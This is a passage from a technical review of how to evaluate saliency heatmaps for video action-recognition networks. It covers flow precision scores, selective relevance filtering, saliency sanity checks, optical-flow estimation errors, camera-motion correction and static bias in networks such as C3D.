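| Deep Taylor decomposition | 27.79% | 41.09% | 13.30 | 1.48 |
| Grad-CAM | 28.17% | 36.12% | 7.95 | 1.28 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 42.89% | 45.76% | 2.87 | 1.07 |

Guided backpropagation had the best score in the study, 47.48%, which means that more than half of the voxels it highlighted were outside the flow mask. The researchers treat relevance on voxels with little flow as incorrectly assigned. By that standard, most of the voxels that each method highlighted were incorrect.

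Scores vary widely around these averages, with standard deviations near 17 percentage points. If those deviations describe the spread over clips and the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the filtered deep Taylor heatmaps scored between 24% and 58%. Many unfiltered ones would fall in the same range, so a single clip's score is weak evidence of which kind of heatmap produced it.

The averages are much more certain. If the 12,219 clips were independent, a standard deviation of 17 points would give a standard error of 0.15 points. Clips cut from the same video resemble each other, but even if each video counted as a single observation, the standard error would be about 0.5 points. Random variation in the choice of clips is therefore unlikely to explain even Guided Grad-CAM's gain of 2.87 points.

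It is much harder to say whether any of the scores are good, because the paper doesn't report what percentage of voxels were moving. If 25% were moving, unfiltered deep Taylor would be barely better than random highlighting, and guided backpropagation would be almost twice as good. If 45% were moving, guided backpropagation would be close to chance, and unfiltered deep Taylor and Grad-CAM would be well below it.

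The scores limit the possible base rate only if we know how much of the clip a heatmap highlights. Suppose deep Taylor highlighted 90% of the voxels. At a precision of 27.79%, moving highlighted voxels would make up 25% of the clip. The other 10% of the clip could be all still or all moving, so the base rate would be between 25% and 35%. Such high coverage is plausible, since the 2019 pull-up heatmap did cover most of the scene. But in 2020 the researchers centred the heatmaps on zero to remove negligible relevance. If that left only half of the voxels highlighted, the base rate could be anywhere from 14% to 64%.

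Not knowing the flow estimator or threshold adds to the uncertainty. There must have been some cut-off, or the scores would have been near 100%. It may have been a deliberate threshold or an effect of rounding, since researchers often store flow as images with 256 levels, which turns very small movements into zero. A threshold and rounding would exclude different voxels, and a different cut-off could change the size of the gains as well as the scores.

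Timing adds a smaller uncertainty because the Sobel filter compares the frames before and after the current one, whereas flow usually describes the step from one frame to the next. If an arm stops moving at frame 8, the relevance around it has changed since frame 7, so the filter may keep it. But the flow from frame 8 to frame 9 is zero, so the voxels the filter keeps there count as errors.

### How much of the gain the filter creates

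A filter that keeps values that change over time tends to find movement in any heatmap that follows visible objects. One can see this without a network, in a strip of 12 pixels that shows a bright pole and a bright arm, each three pixels wide, on a dark background. The "heatmap" gives every bright pixel a relevance of 1.

| Frame | Pole | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pixels 2–4 | pixels 7–9 |
| 2 | pixels 2–4 | pixels 8–10 |
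| 3 | pixels 2–4 | pixels 9–11 |

In frame 2, the heatmap highlights six pixels. Only the three on the arm are moving, so its flow precision is 50%. The slope is zero across the pole, which is in the same place in frames 1 and 3, and at pixel 9, which the arm covers in all three frames. The filter keeps only the highlighted pixels with a nonzero slope, 8 and 10, so precision rises to 100%, even though no network was involved.

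By the same arithmetic, the filter would delete an arm that was one pixel wide and moved one pixel per frame. The pixel the arm occupies in frame 2 would be dark in both frame 1 and frame 3, so the slope there would be zero.

Real heatmaps are less tidy, but deep Taylor heatmaps of C3D concentrate on edges, as the 2019 examples show. Edges that stay still tend to keep similar relevance from frame to frame, while the relevance on moving edges shifts with them. Some of deep Taylor's 13-point gain therefore probably comes from movement in the video that the filter detects through the heatmap. That part of the gain would appear even if the network had ignored the movement.

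The filter can also raise precision by removing faint relevance. With non-negative relevance, a voxel can't have a steep slope unless its relevance is high in the frame before or after, so the filter always removes voxels with little relevance throughout. If strong relevance already lay on moving people and faint relevance on the background, keeping only the strongest voxels would raise precision too. A fair comparison would keep the same number of voxels from the original heatmap, chosen by relevance alone.

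Grad-CAM differs because its C3D heatmap has only two values in time for each position, one for each half of the clip. Stretching them over 16 frames produces either a gradual change or a single jump. The filter then keeps the places where the two halves differ most, which can hardly show how a limb moved. Precision still rose by 8 points, which suggests that large differences between the halves tend to occur where something is moving, for instance because the person has changed position.

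The small gain for Guided Grad-CAM counts somewhat against the idea that the filter adds motion to every heatmap. Guided Grad-CAM heatmaps are finely detailed and follow edges, so they might be expected to gain as much as deep Taylor's. Perhaps the filter had little still background left to remove, because the Grad-CAM part already confines the heatmap to a smaller area. Or the relevance on still objects may flicker from frame to frame, and the filter would then keep much of it. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

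Applying the same filter to an edge map and to the heatmaps of a C3D network with random weights would show how much of the gain comes from the filter itself. If both gained about 13 points, the improvement in deep Taylor's score would not be evidence about C3D's use of motion. None of the four methods in the study serves as such a control.

### Guided backpropagation and the sanity checks

Hiley and colleagues also measured how much the methods agreed on which voxels were relevant to motion. Guided backpropagation overlapped little with the others, which was one reason to doubt its high precision. The comparison is like a majority vote, in which a method that disagrees with the rest is more likely to be wrong.

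The voting methods are not independent, because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heatmaps of two of the others and so should agree with them to some extent. Low overlap can also result from a difference in size. If one heatmap highlights 5% of a clip and another 50%, the area they share is at most a tenth of the area they cover together, even when the smaller one lies entirely inside the larger.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) give a stronger reason for doubt in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which tests whether heatmaps change when the network does. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A heatmap that hardly changes in these tests can't be explaining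 what the original network learned.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The two methods that failed had the highest flow precision before the other two were filtered. Adebayo and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation's heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

They showed how this can happen with a network that has a single 3×3 kernel. Each unit is either on or off, and the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding units are on. Across a uniform patch of sky, the pattern of on and off units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At the outline of a bird, the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, so the outline stands out even if the kernel's weights are random.

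If a similar effect occurred in C3D, guided backpropagation would have the same advantage on flow precision as an edge map. Its heatmap could overlap with the flow because both respond to contrast in the video, even if C3D did not use the movement.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation's heatmaps didn't change at all when they randomised the model's weights, but they later corrected this in an erratum. The heatmaps do become distorted once the randomisation reaches the lower layers, but they are insensitive to randomising the higher ones. Even with every weight randomised, they look much like the input image. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traced the original finding to a bug in the code.

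Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in deep Taylor decomposition and explained why it occurs. When the method passes relevance down a layer using only positive contributions, it multiplies a list of relevances by a matrix without negative numbers. A long chain of such multiplications tends to give the same pattern whatever the starting point. For example, if each layer has two units, and each unit sends 60% of its relevance to the unit below it and 40% to the other, relevance that starts entirely on one unit is split almost evenly after three layers.

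| Layers passed | All relevance starts in the left unit | All relevance starts in the right unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, the heatmap hardly depends on which top unit the relevance came from, so two units that stood for different actions would produce nearly identical heatmaps. On VGG-16, an image network built much like C3D, Sixt and colleagues got almost the same deep Taylor heatmap for the correct class as for a random one.

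In 2019, Hiley and colleagues used a version of deep Taylor that also passes back some negative relevance, which might have reduced the problem. Sixt and colleagues found that the most common setting of that version still converges to a single pattern, while stronger settings converge less but produce noisier heatmaps. The methods on both sides of the majority vote therefore have weaknesses. Guided backpropagation may be wrong, but deep Taylor's disagreement with it is poor evidence of that. Grad-CAM is the only one of the four methods not known to be insensitive to the later layers, but its heatmap is too coarse to locate a moving hand.

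Later studies have questioned how much the sanity checks prove. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that many test images contain one object in the middle of an empty background. A heatmap from a trained network should highlight that object, but one from a random network may too, because there is nothing else to highlight. The heatmaps would then be similar because of the images, not because of a flaw in the method.

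To avoid this, they built tasks where the network had to ignore part of the picture. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network, but only the espresso for the trained one. In these tasks, guided backpropagation passed the check, as plain gradients did. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) provides a smaller piece of supporting evidence. It found that guided backpropagation's heatmaps changed substantially when either the weights or the labels of a small network were random.

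UCF-101 clips often show one person performing one action near the centre, which makes them similar to the images that worried Yona and Greenfeld. On such clips, a random network might well produce heatmaps with high flow precision. That would make precision a weak test of the explanation method, but it wouldn't prove that the method ignores what C3D learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) add, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that noise scores well on these checks. Two heatmaps of noise have almost nothing in common, so a method that produced only noise would get an excellent score for sensitivity to the weights. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the patch should stay irrelevant after the randomisation, so a faithful heatmap would keep part of its structure.

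Binder and colleagues then replaced parts of images with blurred copies and measured how the network's output changed. Guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients at identifying the parts that mattered. But Sixt and colleagues cite a stricter test, in which researchers remove the highlighted pixels and retrain the network from scratch. In that test, guided backpropagation did worse than choosing pixels at random. Retraining avoids testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on, though the new network may learn to rely on different pixels.

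*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still treats the randomisation checks as necessary for an explanation but not sufficient, and describes guided backpropagation's failure on them as their most-discussed result. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the paths that relevance takes through a network as well as the final heatmaps. For some methods, the paths clearly differ between trained and random networks even when the heatmaps look alike. Information about the weights can therefore be present in the backward calculation but missing from the heatmap, which is all that flow precision uses.

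These experiments make guided backpropagation's first place in the 2020 results hard to interpret, because the 2020 study has no edge-map score to compare with. However, they all used still images, so they don't establish how insensitive the method is on C3D.

### Later work with the filter

The same group later developed selective relevance for video with sound. In *VADR*, Taylor, Hiley and colleagues (2020) separated temporal from non-temporal information in networks that combine the two. In *Explainable Multimodal Activity Recognition for Interpretable Coalition Situational Understanding*, Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2020) extended the filter, calling it selective audio-visual relevance. In *SAVR*, Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2020) demonstrated it in a dashboard for monitoring events in a city in real time.

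The work belonged to DAIS ITA, a British and American defence research programme. According to DAIS ITA's *Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the group tested the filter on three further video networks, MARS, MERS and SlowFast, and released it in the open-source package torchexplain. In a clip of an explosion, the filter marked the origin of the blast and parts of the debris cloud's leading edge as relevant for their motion, and other debris as spatially relevant. The programme rated the technology's readiness at 3 to 4 on a nine-level scale, roughly the stage of laboratory trials.

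The published summaries of these projects contain no flow scores, and no later study appears to have reused the precision score. The 2020 measurements therefore still cover only one network and one video dataset.

*Attend Before Attention* (2026) also uses optical flow, to study AutoGaze, a system that selects which patches of a video a larger model should process. The paper tests whether AutoGaze selects moving patches more often than still ones. It uses Flying Chairs, a dataset of image pairs that includes flow maps, so the result doesn't depend on a flow estimator. Unlike the UCF-101 study, it also measures the visual detail in each patch, by calculating how much the output of a small edge filter varies. With both measurements, one can compare moving and still patches that have equally busy textures and check whether AutoGaze still selects the moving ones more often.

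## Where optical flow misreports motion

Web videos don't come with true flow maps, so flow precision depends on estimated flow, which contains errors. Even a perfect flow field would only describe how the picture shifts, which can differ from how people and objects move. Camera movement causes the largest difference because it can put nearly the whole frame inside the flow mask.

### Apparent and physical motion

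A smooth, evenly coloured ball turning on its axis under a fixed lamp produces no optical flow, because the shading stays in place and successive frames are identical. If the ball stays still and the lamp circles it, the shading moves across the surface and produces flow, although the ball hasn't moved.

Ordinary videos contain milder versions of both. A plain bowling ball shows its path down the lane but not its spin, and a cyclist's shadow produces flow on still ground. Changes in lighting can also look like movement. In the earlier brightness-constancy example, a motion of two pixels darkened a pixel by 20 units, but the equation would be the same if a cloud had caused the darkening. RAFT matches learned features instead of raw brightness, so uniform dimming should affect it less. It can still report flow at the edge of a shadow, because the edge does travel across the picture.

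Optical flow is a better reference for changes in the image than for the movement of people and objects, because a video network receives the same pixels as the flow estimator. The network can't respond to a ball's spin if the spin doesn't change the pixels, so missing flow on the ball does no harm. It can respond to a moving shadow, and an explanation that highlights the shadow would be highlighting motion in the image.

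Hiley and colleagues were interested in movement that belongs to the activity. In their jet-ski example, selective relevance removed the surf and buoys from the heatmap and left the jet ski. They counted this as a success, although the surf and buoys were moving too. Flow precision can't measure this kind of success. Suppose a heatmap highlights 30 voxels on the jet ski, 40 on surf and buoys, and 30 on still background. Its precision is 70%. Removing only the surf and buoys lowers it to 50%, because the 40 removed voxels were all moving.

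### Where estimators fail

The aperture problem can hide movement even when the picture changes. A javelin in flight travels almost along its own length, so the middle of the shaft looks much the same from one frame to the next, and only the tip and tail clearly show the movement. The estimator has to infer the rest of the shaft's motion from neighbouring pixels, which for a thin object are mostly background.

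Optical flow is much harder to estimate in some parts of a picture than in others. *U²Flow* (2026) lists RAFT's errors on Spring, a benchmark with 1920×1080-pixel frames. The table gives the share of pixels whose flow was wrong by more than one pixel.

| Difficult pixels | Share wrong | Easier pixels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine detail | 64.1% | Less detail | 6.4% |
| Movement over 40 pixels | 41.4% | Movement under 10 pixels | 3.1% |
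| No match in the other frame | 39.5% | Match exists | 6.0% |
| Sky | 30.2% | Everything else | 5.3% |
| Non-rigid motion | 27.1% | Rigid motion | 4.1% |

Over whole frames, the share was 6.8%. These averages imply that pixels with non-rigid motion made up only about 12% of the total but contained almost half of the errors. This is a problem for action recognition, where most of the moving things are bodies that bend.

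Pixels lack a match in the next frame mainly because of occlusion. When an arm swings in front of a wall, the part of the wall it newly covers is missing from the next frame, so the estimator has to infer that part's flow from the surroundings and may assign it the arm's movement. These inferred values lie along the outlines of moving people, where heatmaps that follow edges have much of their relevance.

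The sky result reflects the lack of texture, which is also a problem on the walls and floors of a sports hall.

Motion blur smears a fast racquet over several pixels and mixes it with the background, leaving no sharp pattern to match. In the comparison by Bargatin and colleagues, RAFT's average error rises from 1.61 pixels on the clean version of Sintel to 2.86 on the final version, which includes motion blur. Poor image quality can have an even larger effect. The estimator in *Foundation Model Driven Optical Flow* (2026) had an average error of 1.411 pixels on clean Spring frames, and corrupting the frames changed its flow by 3.328 pixels on average. That change is more than three times a one-pixel threshold, though it isn't a measured error. UCF-101 consists of compressed web videos, so flow estimated from them may be less reliable than results on clean benchmarks suggest.

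Small objects are difficult too. *FlyingDrones* tested 88 trained models from 16 families on rendered drones, half of which covered no more than 155 pixels of a 1920×1080 frame. Its baseline predicted no movement. On frames shrunk to 480×270, the best model of each family reduced the baseline's error on the drones by only 16–50%. The drones moved about 1.7 pixels per frame at that size, and the lowest average error was 0.87 pixels. Errors of that size could easily remove a drone from a flow mask with a one-pixel threshold. On full-size frames, the best model reduced the baseline's error by 79%.

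C3D's frames are only 112 pixels wide, and a tennis ball in them may cover just a few pixels. Computing flow on the original frames and then shrinking the mask is therefore better, although UCF-101's originals are only 320 pixels wide. Rankings of flow estimators on large frames may not help in choosing one for small frames. ARFlow, which is trained without ground-truth flow, came first on the drone videos with the smallest frames but was among the weaker families on those with the largest.

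Very fast movement increases the error even for recent estimators. *MegaFlow* (2026) has an average error of 0.91 pixels on clean Sintel, but 4.84 pixels where the true movement exceeds 40 pixels. Very slow movement can fall below the threshold even when the estimate is accurate. An arm that rises by 0.2 pixels per frame never passes a one-pixel threshold, although it travels 3 pixels over a 16-frame clip. Comparing frames further apart would detect the arm's movement, but it would also make fast movements larger and harder to match.

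### What benchmark errors mean for the flow mask

The best estimators are much more accurate than RAFT. Bargatin and colleagues reduced the share of bad pixels on KITTI from RAFT's 5.10% to 3.23%. On Spring, their estimates were off by more than one pixel at 3.19% of pixels, and their average error was 0.278 pixels, compared with 1.476 for RAFT. Part of the improvement on Spring comes from tuning on its training videos, since the RAFT entry was not tuned on them.

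The estimator in *FAST* did well on KITTI's background but worse on moving foreground objects, especially when a large movement carried them out of the frame. *FAST* also notes that KITTI's annotations are imperfect around object boundaries, so some of the measured error there may come from the annotations rather than the estimator.

An error in estimated flow changes a flow mask only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. If a racquet moves 20 pixels and the estimate is 14, the racquet stays in the mask despite the 6-pixel error. If the estimate for a still wall is 1.2 pixels, the error is much smaller but the wall enters the mask. RAFT's high error rate for fast movement may therefore have little effect on the mask, while small errors on still surfaces can change it a lot.

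Average errors don't show how common such small errors are. PWC-Net, an older estimator, has an average error of 2.29 pixels on Spring, not drastically worse than RAFT's 1.48. But 82% of PWC-Net's pixels are off by more than one pixel, compared with 7% of RAFT's. RAFT's average evidently comes from large errors in a few places, while PWC-Net is slightly wrong at most pixels. A one-pixel threshold could therefore work with RAFT but be useless with PWC-Net.

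False flow makes up the largest share of the motion mask in clips where little moves. Suppose 10% of the pixels are moving, and the estimator detects them all but also assigns more than one pixel of flow to 5% of the still ones. The mask then covers 14.5% of the frame, and almost a third of the pixels in it are not moving.

Comparing two videos with the same estimator can cancel some of its errors. Gao and colleagues compared real and predicted robot videos by averaging the distance between their RAFT flow fields over all pixels and 32 steps. They note that this distance "is not an error against measured flow ground truth". Their model's distance was lower than those of four other models by 0.076 to 0.515 pixels, and the differences were statistically clear over 1,024 episodes. These differences are smaller than RAFT's average error on Spring, but they can still be meaningful if RAFT's errors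 are the same on both videos. If the predicted videos are blurrier than the recordings, the errors will differ and part of the distance will come from RAFT.

Errors in the flow mask also partly cancel when researchers compare the flow precision of two heatmaps of the same clip, since both are scored against the same mask. But false flow around a person's outline raises the score of a heatmap that follows edges more than the score of one that fills in the body.

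### When the camera moves

When the camera moves, even still scenery has optical flow. Hiley and colleagues chose not to compute recall because scenery that the heatmap rightly left dark would then count as missed motion. Precision uses the same flow mask, so still scenery that the heatmap highlights counts as correct.

In a hypothetical frame of 100 pixels, a person covers 20 and the background covers 80. A heatmap highlights 15 pixels on the person and 15 on the background. The flow threshold is one pixel.

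| Scene | Flow on person | Flow on background | Base rate | Flow precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still camera, person runs | 3 pixels | 0 pixels | 20% | 50% |
| Camera pans, person stands still | 3 pixels | 3 pixels | 100% | 100% |
| Camera follows the runner | 0 pixels | 3 pixels | 80% | 50% |

When the camera pans past a person standing still, every pixel counts as moving, so any heatmap scores 100%, even one that highlights only the wall behind them. In practice, the scores would be slightly lower because estimators miss some movement on blank surfaces. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because the base rate is also 100%, which makes the formula divide by zero.

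If the camera follows the runner, the mask covers the background instead of the runner. A heatmap would then score 0% if it highlighted only the runner and 100% if it highlighted only the background. A real runner's swinging arms and legs would still produce some flow, but much of the torso could drop out of the mask, even though the person is running just as fast as in front of the still camera.

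Averaging over many clips can hide these effects. Suppose the camera pans in 30% of clips, and precision in those clips is 100% with or without selective relevance. In the other 70%, selective relevance raises precision from 20% to 40%. The average over all clips then rises from 44% to 58%, so the panning clips inflate both scores and reduce the measured gain from 20 points to 14.

Hiley and colleagues don't report how often the camera moves in their clips, so the size of this effect on their results is unknown, though their scores are consistent with a large one. The average precision of their seven kinds of heatmap ranges from 28% to 47%, but the standard deviations are all between 16.7 and 18.9 points. The spreads could be this similar if the scores depended heavily on how much of each clip was moving, and camera movement changes that more than almost anything else. Other differences between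 the clips could also explain the similarity.

Camera flow can be useful to the network. People filming a long jump usually turn the camera to follow the jumper, and a network could learn to recognise the event partly from the background moving across the frame. Relevance on that background would then be relevance to motion, and the total flow would be the right reference. Testing whether relevance lies on the athlete's own movement requires removing the camera's contribution from the flow first. Computing precision with and without that contribution would show how much of the score depends on the camera.

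### Removing the camera's movement

Residual flow is the flow left after subtracting the part caused by the camera. A common way to estimate the camera's part is to fit a homography, a formula with eight adjustable numbers that describes how the image of a flat surface changes when the camera moves. The software chooses the numbers that best match the flow of the background, then uses the formula to predict where every pixel would go if only the camera had moved. If H(x, y) is the predicted position of the pixel at (x, y), then

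residual flow = measured flow − (H(x, y) − (x, y))

Fitting a homography to the background and subtracting its motion from the flow works for pans, tilts and zooms from a fixed spot, and for scenes that are flat or far away. It fails when the camera travels past things at different distances. If the camera moves sideways and shifts a distant wall by 2 pixels and a nearby post by 6, a homography that fits the wall leaves about 4 pixels of flow on the post, which hasn't moved. The method also depends on identifying which pixels are background. If a gymnast fills most of the frame, the homography may fit the gymnast's motion instead and leave the residual flow on the wall.

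Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen by the Mean*, used a similar correction to measure how much the subjects of generated videos move. They computed flow with RAFT, located the subject with an object detector, subtracted the flow predicted by a camera transform fitted to the background, and averaged the remaining flow inside the subject's region. By this measure, their method for increasing motion added between 0.68 and 1.82 pixels per frame on five video generators. Ten people who compared pairs of videos from three of the generators also tended to see more motion in those made with the method. This is some evidence that the corrected flow corresponds to movement that people notice.

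Yin and colleagues needed accurate flow only inside the subject's region, so leftover flow on a nearby post wouldn't affect their average. Flow precision also requires accurate flow outside that region, because leftover flow on the post would make relevance there count as correct when it should count as an error.

A simpler correction is to subtract the median background flow, computed separately for the horizontal and vertical components. In a 3-pixel pan across a distant scene, the median is 3 pixels, so the background's flow drops to zero. But in a zoom, opposite sides of the picture move in opposite directions, so the median is close to zero and subtracting it removes almost nothing. The median also fails when a person covers more than half the frame, unless the person has first been separated from the background.

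Flow inpainting estimates locally how much of the flow comes from camera motion. In *Unsupervised Motion Saliency Map Estimation Based on Optical Flow Inpainting*, Maczyta, Bouthemy and Le Meur (2019) first looked for sharp boundaries in the flow field, which usually surround objects that move on their own. They then erased the flow inside each enclosed region and filled the hole smoothly from the flow around it. The filled-in values estimate the flow the region would have if it moved with its surroundings, and the residual is the difference between these values and the measured flow. They did this once with the next frame and once with the previous one, and kept the smaller result at each pixel to reduce false detections.

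Maczyta and colleagues tested the method on 20 videos with hand-made outlines of the main moving object. Its maps, scaled from 0 to 1, differed from the outlines by 0.043 on average. The maps from a naive version, which fitted one simple camera motion to the whole frame and subtracted it everywhere, differed by 0.453. When they used the same kind of camera model only to fill the enclosed regions, the difference was 0.044, so the simple model doesn't seem to be the main reason the naive version did worse.

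The naive version probably did badly because it left small residuals all over the background. The formula that turned residuals into map values was steep:

map value = 1 − e^(−1.5 × residual in pixels)

A residual of half a pixel becomes 0.53, so slight errors in the camera model can make a whole background appear to move. Choosing the best threshold for the maps narrowed the gap between the naive version and inpainting, which then reached 0.612 and 0.751 on a score that combines precision and recall. A flow mask needs a threshold anyway, so subtracting a simple camera motion may work better for this purpose than the first comparison suggests.

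Inpainting needs a visible boundary in the flow and some background around the object, so it could fail on a close-up. It also finds what moves differently from its surroundings, which may not be what matters to the action. In a video of a kite surfer, it also marked the sea foam. In a video of a walking cow, it left out the legs that were briefly on the ground. If a heatmap highlighted a planted leg, its flow precision would fall, although people recognise walking by the alternation of planted and swinging legs.

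Raising the flow threshold is the crudest remedy. A threshold of 4 pixels would exclude the background in a 3-pixel pan, but it would also exclude every slow limb, and it would not exclude the background in a clip that pans at 6 pixels. Thresholds are more useful when the camera is still or the software has already removed its movement. *ACWM-RM* uses one on robot videos, where the background is mostly static, and counts a pixel as moving if MegaFlow estimates a shift of more than 2 pixels between frames sampled eight times a second. At 30 frames per second, the same speed would be about half a pixel per frame.

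*ACWM-RM* also discards moving regions whose bounding box covers less than 0.05% of the frame. This removes specks of false flow, but in a 112×112 frame the limit would be about 6 pixels, and a juggling ball might not be much larger.

The researchers used the data to set thresholds for the robot's arm positions. They plotted how far the arms moved in many clips, found one peak from jitter and another from real movement, and set each threshold slightly above the dip between the two. The same method could work for residual flow if its values also form two separate peaks.

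### Following points over longer spans

Ordinary optical flow compares two frames at a time. A point tracker follows a chosen point through the whole clip, recording its position in each frame and whether it is hidden. This helps with slow movement, because the small shifts add up over the clip, and with occlusion, because the tracker can mark a point as hidden instead of giving it an unreliable flow estimate.

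*Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (Allen, Doersch and colleagues, 2025) compares tracks and optical flow on two collections of generated videos. It uses rank correlations to compare the automatic measures with people's ratings of how fast the objects and the camera moved.

| Rating and measure | EvalCrafter videos | VideoPhy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Object speed, flow magnitude | 0.57 | 0.63 |
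| Object speed, track length | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Camera speed, flow magnitude | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Camera speed, track radius | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Tracks were better than flow for camera speed, but for object speed they matched flow on one dataset and did worse on the other. Scores from a network trained on tracks had correlations of 0.29 and 0.25 with people's ratings of how consistent the motion looked, slightly higher than the 0.28 and 0.20 for a measure based on RAFT. So tracks are not clearly a better record of motion in general, and their advantage for checking heatmaps would have to come from slow or partly hidden movement.

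In one video, a beer glass disappears by collapsing into the table. People rated the video as unrealistic, but it scored well on every automatic measure because the movement was smooth and easy to follow. This mismatch matters less for a flow mask, which only has to record that the glass moved.

To use tracks for flow precision, one could count a voxel as moving if the point that passes through it travels far enough during the clip. Adding up the point's shifts from frame to frame would measure this distance poorly, since jitter of 0.1 pixels per frame adds up to 1.5 pixels over 15 steps. *ACWM-RM* avoids this for robot arms by taking the greatest distance between any two positions in the clip, which stays small if the arm only trembles. Tracks also include the camera's movement, so they need the same kind of correction as flow. A rule based on the whole clip also makes the mask less precise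 in time. If an arm rests for eight frames and then swings, it counts as moving from the first frame, and relevance on the resting arm would count as relevance on motion.

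## Whether video networks use the motion that flow marks

Even a perfect flow mask would show only where things move, and a network may have classified the action using something else. Many video networks have a static bias, a tendency to rely on objects and scenery visible in single frames. The strength of this bias varies with the network and the task. Researchers measure it by changing the input and recording how the output changes.

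### Four cases behind one score

A network can rely on movement or on appearance, and its heatmap can lie on moving or on still areas.

| | Heatmap on a moving area | Heatmap on a still area |
|---|---|---|
| Network relies on movement | A racquet, because it sweeps through an arc | The hands in a push-up, because they stay put while the body rises |
| Network relies on appearance | A racquet, because of its shape | The lines of a tennis court |
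| Flow precision | High | Low |

Any of these heatmaps could be perfectly faithful. Flow precision separates the two columns, but whether the network uses motion depends on the row.

If a network has a static bias towards scenery, a faithful heatmap should have low flow precision. Suppose a network recognises tennis mainly from the court. A faithful heatmap that highlights 80 voxels on the court and 20 on the swinging racquet has a flow precision of 20%. A method that always highlights the moving player, whatever the network uses, would score close to 100%. Anyone choosing between these methods by flow precision would pick the second, which doesn't reveal the network's bias.

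A faithful heatmap of a network that recognises the racquet by its shape could also score 100%, so a high score is weak evidence that a network uses motion. Suppose half of all networks rely on motion and half on appearance. Suppose also that faithful heatmaps score high for 90% of the motion-based networks, and for 60% of the appearance-based ones because the people and equipment they recognise are usually moving. A high score then raises the probability that a network relies on motion from 50% to only 60% (0.45 ÷ 0.75), while a low score reduces it to 20% (0.05 ÷ 0.25).

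On UCF-101, the dataset behind the 2020 scores, a network can classify most videos from appearance alone. In *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022) trained an image network on single frames, and it reached 65.6% accuracy across the 101 actions. They picked five actions that this network often confused with one another, including push-ups and lunges. After further training, it still reached 74.2% on those five, where guessing would give 20%.

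### What networks get from optical flow

Some networks receive optical flow as an input, so researchers can test what the networks get from it. In *On the Integration of Optical Flow and Action Recognition*, Sevilla-Lara, Jampani and colleagues (2017) used a leading design of the time, in which one network classifies single frames and a separate network classifies blocks of five successive flow fields. They altered UCF-101 videos at test time and measured each network's accuracy.

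| Change to the video | Accuracy from flow | Accuracy from frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.85% | 85.43% |
| Flow fields shuffled within each block | 78.64% | not tested |
| Frames shuffled before computing flow | 59.55% | not tested |
| Colours replaced using a random colour map | 84.30% | 34.23% |
| Colour channels rescaled | 85.71% | 62.65% |

Shuffling the flow fields breaks up the path of a limb over time but leaves every flow vector correct, and it lowered accuracy by only 8 percentage points. Shuffling the frames before computing flow produces vectors that no longer describe real movement but still outline the things that moved. Accuracy was then 27 points below the original but still far above the 1% expected from guessing.

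Sevilla-Lara and colleagues concluded that flow helps mainly because it is invariant to appearance. Two people doing the same exercise in different clothes produce similar flow, so a network needs fewer examples to learn the exercise. The colour changes support this, since a random colour map lowered the frame network's accuracy by 51 points and the flow network's by less than 3.

The shuffling results are less conclusive. Each block covers only about a fifth of a second, and its successive flow fields are often nearly the same, so changing their order may remove little information. The 27-point loss also suggests that correct flow vectors matter, although some of the loss may come from testing the network on flow unlike any it had seen in training.

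Flow also contains shape. Ilic and colleagues trained their image network on single flow fields and got 29.4% accuracy on the 101 actions, because outlines, such as that of a moving violinist, are visible in the flow. A network that receives only flow may therefore still recognise some actions by their outlines.

A network can still recognize many actions from flow without the original pictures. Benschop, van Gemert and colleagues (2026), in *Motion representations for privacy-aware cross-domain action recognition*, trained a network on motion inputs such as optical flow from a dataset other than UCF-101. It reached about 52% accuracy on UCF-101 without further training, and 83% after seeing 16 examples of each action. These results show how well a network can do with motion alone, but they don't show how much C3D used motion, because C3D also had the pictures.

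### More accurate flow and better recognition

Sevilla-Lara and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the accuracy of a flow estimator and how well a network recognizes actions from its output. They adapted the flow network to each of six estimators, then compared the network's accuracy on UCF-101 with the estimator's end-point error on flow benchmarks. LDOF gave the best recognition despite relatively large errors. If networks needed an accurate record of movement, better estimators should have led to better recognition.

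Accuracy on some pixels seemed to matter more. Lower error correlated with better recognition at 0.89 for pixels that moved less than 10 pixels, and at 0.72 for pixels within 10 pixels of a motion boundary. But with only six estimators, the 95% confidence intervals are very wide, roughly 0.28 to 0.99 for the first correlation and −0.22 to 0.97 for the second.

They also trained two flow estimators to improve recognition directly. Accuracy rose from 56.9% to 59.4% with FlowNet and from 80.9% to 81.5% with SpyNet, while the estimators' end-point errors on Sintel increased slightly. For both estimators, this training changed the flow about seven times as much on people as elsewhere.

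*Exploring Temporal Information for Improved Video Understanding* (Zhu, 2019) reports a clearer mismatch. The table gives end-point error in pixels for three flow benchmarks and the share of bad pixels for KITTI 2015.

| Test | FlowNet2 | TV-L1 | MotionNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sintel | 6.02 | 10.46 | 11.93 |
| KITTI 2012 | 1.8 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
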